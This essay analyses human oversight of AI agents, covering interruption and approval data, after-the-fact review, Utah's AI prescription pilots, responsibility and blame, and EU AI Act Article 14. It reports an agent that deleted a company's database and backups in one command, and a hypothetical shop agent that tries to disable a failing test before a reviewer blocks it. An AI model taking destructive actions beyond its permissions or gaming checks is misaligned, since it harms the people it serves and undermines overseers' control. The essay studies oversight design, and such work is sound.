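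Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the technology news site *The Decoder*, stresses instead that these users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product before they became experienced.

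Users often interrupted Claude to steer its work. In 32% of interruptions, they wanted to supply missing technical information or correct Claude, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't show how often users interrupted in time to prevent damage.

An agent can also stop on its own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The user then doesn't have to spot every problem, but the agent decides when to stop. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent that is sure of a wrong belief, as Claude Code was about the junctions, won't stop to ask.

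A user who relies on interrupting has only pre-emptability, so their control depends on interrupting in time. Half of Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. A short turn may finish before the user has read what is happening, and the user may stop paying attention during a long one.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent the company's cloud provider a single command that also removed the backups stored with the database, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Once the agent had sent that command, there was no later step for a person to interrupt. The account comes from the company's founder, who posted it on X.

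MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back. But the outage lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted some of its customers' businesses. A permission that didn't extend to deleting databases would have helped, as would a provider that kept deleted data for a week before erasing it, but a faster reaction from the founder would not have.

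### Checking the work afterwards

Review after the fact gives the agent the most freedom, because the user learns of an action only once it is over. It works well when the result has not yet taken effect. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed changes to the code waiting in the morning. He could reject any of them and waste only the agent's time.

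Once an action has taken effect, the user needs a way to undo it. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review because version control, which stores earlier versions, makes the edits easy to reverse. But stored versions and backups protect against an agent only if it has no access to them. The junction accident destroyed the developer's saved versions along with the files, and PocketOS lost its database and backups to a single command.

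When there are too many results to check, a reviewer can look at a sample. A cautious organisation starts by checking everything and relaxes as the record grows. Utah is trying this with medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health, a company from New York, announced a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to adults. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

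| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors must approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

The doctors begin with management by consent. From stage 2, they can only correct a prescription after it has been issued, when the patient may already have been using it for a week. This is a reasonable risk for acne, which the company chose because its treatment is well understood and low-risk.

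To move to the next stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These targets are less demanding than they sound. If the system agrees with doctors in 95 of the first 100 cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 89%. Even 500 patients without a serious adverse event would not rule out a rate of one in 170. Doctors who see the AI's prescription before deciding for themselves may also agree with it too readily (automation bias). They could avoid this by writing down their own choice first.

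Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, shows how an agreement rate can depend on the way it is measured. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions from a list of 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with the AI's renewal decisions in 91% of cases, or 97% after a second doctor's review, so whether the system would meet a 95% target depends on which figure is used.

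Sampling in the third stage will also miss rare mistakes for a long time. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month and two contain an error that causes no obvious side effect, a doctor who reads 20 has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them. It would take four months for that chance to pass 50%. Reviewing every side effect is therefore at least as important as sampling, because it directs the doctor to cases where something has gone wrong.

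Utah controls who may loosen the oversight better than most users of AI agents do. A Claude Code user can turn on automatic approval whenever they feel confident. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to have evidence and the state's signature first, and the company's permission lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it. But this control depends on the right people taking part. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had not been told of the Doctronic agreement beforehand, so the state's own medical experts could review it only after it was made.

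### A worked design for one agent

These arrangements fit different actions, so a single agent can use all of them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions.

Consider an agent that looks after a small online shop and takes 1,000 actions a week. The numbers are invented.

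| Action | Times a week | Can the owner undo it? | Stakes | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files, editing a copy of the website, running tests | 930 | Yes | Low | The agent works freely in a sandbox |
| Emailing a customer about an order | 50 | No | Low | An automated reviewer checks each email, and the owner reads a sample |
| Putting a new version on the live website | 5 | Mostly | High | The owner approves the plan and the finished version |
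| Refunding a customer | 15 | Rarely | High | The owner approves each refund |
| Deleting customer records or backups | 0 | No | High | The agent has no access |

The owner makes 25 decisions a week: five plans, five new versions and 15 refunds. At three minutes each, they take an hour and a quarter. Answering 1,000 prompts would take over four hours at 15 seconds each, which is a twelfth of the time the owner spends on each decision.

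The emails could start under stricter rules, as in Utah. The owner approves the first 100, reads the next 400 after the agent has sent them, and then reads five a week plus any that lead to a complaint. If the agent ever sends one customer another's address, the owner goes back to approving every email. The agent can't change these stages, and the owner changes them in a separate program, so that clicking "don't ask again" when tired doesn't change them by accident.

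Suppose the owner asks for a page offering 5% off and accepts the agent's plan. The agent builds the page on the copy, where a test fails. It tries to switch the test off, the automated reviewer blocks this, and the agent repairs the page instead. The owner looks over the finished page and approves it without noticing that the checkout takes 50% off. When the first complaint arrives, from a customer who paid full price an hour earlier, the owner restores the old version within a minute.

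By then, 12 people have bought goods at half price. Restoring the website does not undo their orders, which is why the table entry is "mostly". Nobody has tested this combination as a whole. Its weakest point is the sorting, because the owner has to consider everything each action can affect, including the orders that a wrong price would bring in. A fixed limit would have worked better here than a third look at the page. The checkout could have refused any discount above 20%, whoever entered it.

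## Who answers for the outcome, and what does the law ask of the overseer?

The shop owner who approved a page with the wrong discount would probably accept the blame, because they could have checked the price at checkout and refused the page. Blame is harder to assign when the person in charge cannot steer the work or has no good way to tell that it is going wrong.

*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report by David Woods and colleagues, describes a responsibility-authority double bind, in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think it requires. This breaks the HAVEit rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority.

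After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures. Managers at one US nuclear plant, for example, ordered staff to follow theirs to the letter, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Technicians broke the rules if they departed from a bad procedure, were held responsible for the poor result if they followed it, and fell behind if they waited for permission to deviate. So they quietly bent the rules, which one worker called "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

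Advice from a machine can create the same bind. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods considered a computer that asks its user for data, makes a diagnosis and offers a solution to accept or reject. The user is responsible for the result, but the computer controls how the problem gets solved. Woods warned that such users may reject everything, or accept everything because they can't risk overriding the computer and being wrong. But people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over the responsibility along with the authority.

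Hindsight makes this worse. Suppose a program recommends sending a patient home. The doctor is at fault for agreeing if the patient collapses, for disagreeing if the program was right, and for choosing the wrong treatment even after correctly distrusting the program.

A permission prompt offers a similar yes-or-no choice. Users of AI agents are often better off than the user Woods imagined, because they can ask the agent for its reasons or for another approach. Being able to ask helps a programmer with time to spare much more than an employee whose manager expects 200 approvals a day.

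### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this tendency after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, says that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense.

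Three Mile Island is one of Elish's cases. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it traced those actions partly to poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

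Operators in a moral crumple zone may still deserve some of the blame. After the Tempe crash, the operator, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, much of the blame fell on Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. We can't tell from a few famous accidents how often blame falls on the wrong person.

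### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and justice. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The left column paraphrases the legal text, which is in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

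| The overseer must be able to | Example: a recruiter supervising an agent that screens job applications |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that it misreads unusual CV layouts, and notice if it suddenly rejects far more people |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Read the application before trusting a low score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "62" is a rank or a percentage |
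| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Invite someone the agent rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the agent before it sends any rejections |

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

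The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that the Act requires someone who can override the system, not just someone who is present. This directly addresses the double bind. The provision on automation bias is weaker because it requires only awareness of the bias, and research on automation found that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

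None of this applies yet. The rules for the areas in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later, but the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and stay outside Article 14 as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Most companies update their agents often, so whether Article 14 applies may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

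### An agent that works all night

Suppose the recruitment agent runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., while the recruiter is asleep and cannot press the stop button. It reads 400 applications and rejects 360. In the morning the recruiter has an hour to check the rejections, or ten seconds for each. The recruiter can override any rejection, but will rarely know which ones to override. If the agent has already emailed the applicants, some may have accepted other jobs.

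Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow what a system is doing in real time and that it is technically possible to stop the system or reverse its actions, both of which are hard to achieve with agents. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that Article 14 in effect requires choosing a suitable kind of oversight case by case while the agent runs, which no existing software for controlling agents does.

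Asking a person to approve everything does not solve the problem either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". It may not even satisfy the letter, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that people can't oversee agents just by reacting to them, but argues that oversight arranged in advance can meet Article 14. For example, the recruiter could approve the selection criteria before the agent starts, and the agent could rank applicants and draft letters without being able to send them. In the morning, the recruiter would spend two minutes on each of 30 rejections, some borderline and some picked at random. This way, the recruiter could catch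 a problem before any applicant received a letter.

This seems the better reading, because Article 14 says oversight should suit the system's autonomy and the context. But no regulator has applied the article to an agent, and the European standard meant to spell out its requirements was still a draft in April 2026.

### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid answering for the harm. Yet keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability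 Even With Humans in the Loop*.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

A welfare office that wants software to flag possible fraud could plant false accusations among the flagged cases and count how many its staff catch. If they catch one in five, the office can't present staff review as its main safeguard. It could still argue that the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff did without it, but it would have to do so openly. A small agency might struggle to pay for such a trial, which is a reason for agencies to share results but doesn't justify assuming that review works.

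Defenders of human oversight can reply that a named overseer who catches few mistakes in advance is still useful, because someone has to answer for the decision and be able to change it. This is a good argument for appeals. A recruiter who hears an appeal has one disputed rejection to consider instead of 360, and also hears from the applicant, who can point out that the agent mistook a year of parental leave for unemployment.

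But an appeal helps only people who know that something went wrong, and it comes too late for a deleted database. Naming an overseer provides real accountability only if that person could have prevented the mistake. If a manager allowed one hour for 360 rejections, the manager should answer for the mistakes the recruiter missed. Otherwise the recruiter becomes the crumple zone, taking the blame for mistakes they had too little time to catch. An agency could reasonably apply Green's test and also name an overseer.

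Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't give people a right to sue. An applicant whose rejection nobody properly reviewed would have to use another law, such as discrimination or data protection law, or rely on the authorities to act.

### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

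The US government says that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander might satisfy the directive by switching on a missile defence system for two hours in an area closed to friendly aircraft, even though nobody approves each launch. The 2023 version also requires realistic testing. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

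This approach suits fast machines better than a stop button does, because people can exercise their judgment while they still have time to think. But the wording makes a breach hard to prove. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made its own decision, in about a minute and with poor information, and it is unclear whether that was enough to meet the standard of "appropriate levels". Article 14 is harder to satisfy at high speed, but a tester can check whether an overseer can do what it lists.

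### Developer, deployer or user?

Suppose a small firm uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and a third supplies the tool that sends the emails. Who has to make sure that a person can oversee the agent?

Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of an agent depends on the agent's intended use, and a general-purpose agent can be used for almost anything. According to draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material suggests such uses. So if the agent's instructions explain how to sort job applicants' CVs, a high-risk use, the company that built it probably has to provide the required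 oversight.

If that company has ruled out recruitment throughout, the firm changes the agent's purpose by using it to screen applicants, and legally becomes the provider. It must then design oversight for a system it didn't build. The original provider would normally have to help by providing documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. The firm is then responsible for something it lacks the means to do, much like the technicians at the nuclear plant. Unlike them, it can avoid this by not using the agent for recruitment, which may be what the lawmakers intended.

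The deployer's duties are also unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to design and explain oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to carry them out. If the provider's instructions require a recruiter to read 30 rejections before any letters go out, a firm that skips this step has arguably broken its general duty to follow instructions. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this duty extends to complex oversight. One question on the compliance checklist for recruiters in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is whether the developer, the recruiter or someone else is responsible for oversight.

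The maker of the email tool falls outside the Act's main categories, so its duties depend mostly on contracts. The gaps widen when agents from different organisations deal with each other. Reid and colleagues found that the deployer can then no longer apply the available controls, and that no existing organisation is positioned to manage some of the risks.

Many agents are not high-risk. Tidying folders on a programmer's computer is not among the uses in Annex III, so Article 14 would not have protected the developer who lost 48,218 files. Other laws may decide who pays. Under a 2024 EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, the maker of defective software can be liable for destroyed data, unless the data was used for professional purposes. Someone who lost family photos to a faulty agent could have a claim, but a developer who lost work files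 would probably have to rely on the contract with the agent's maker.
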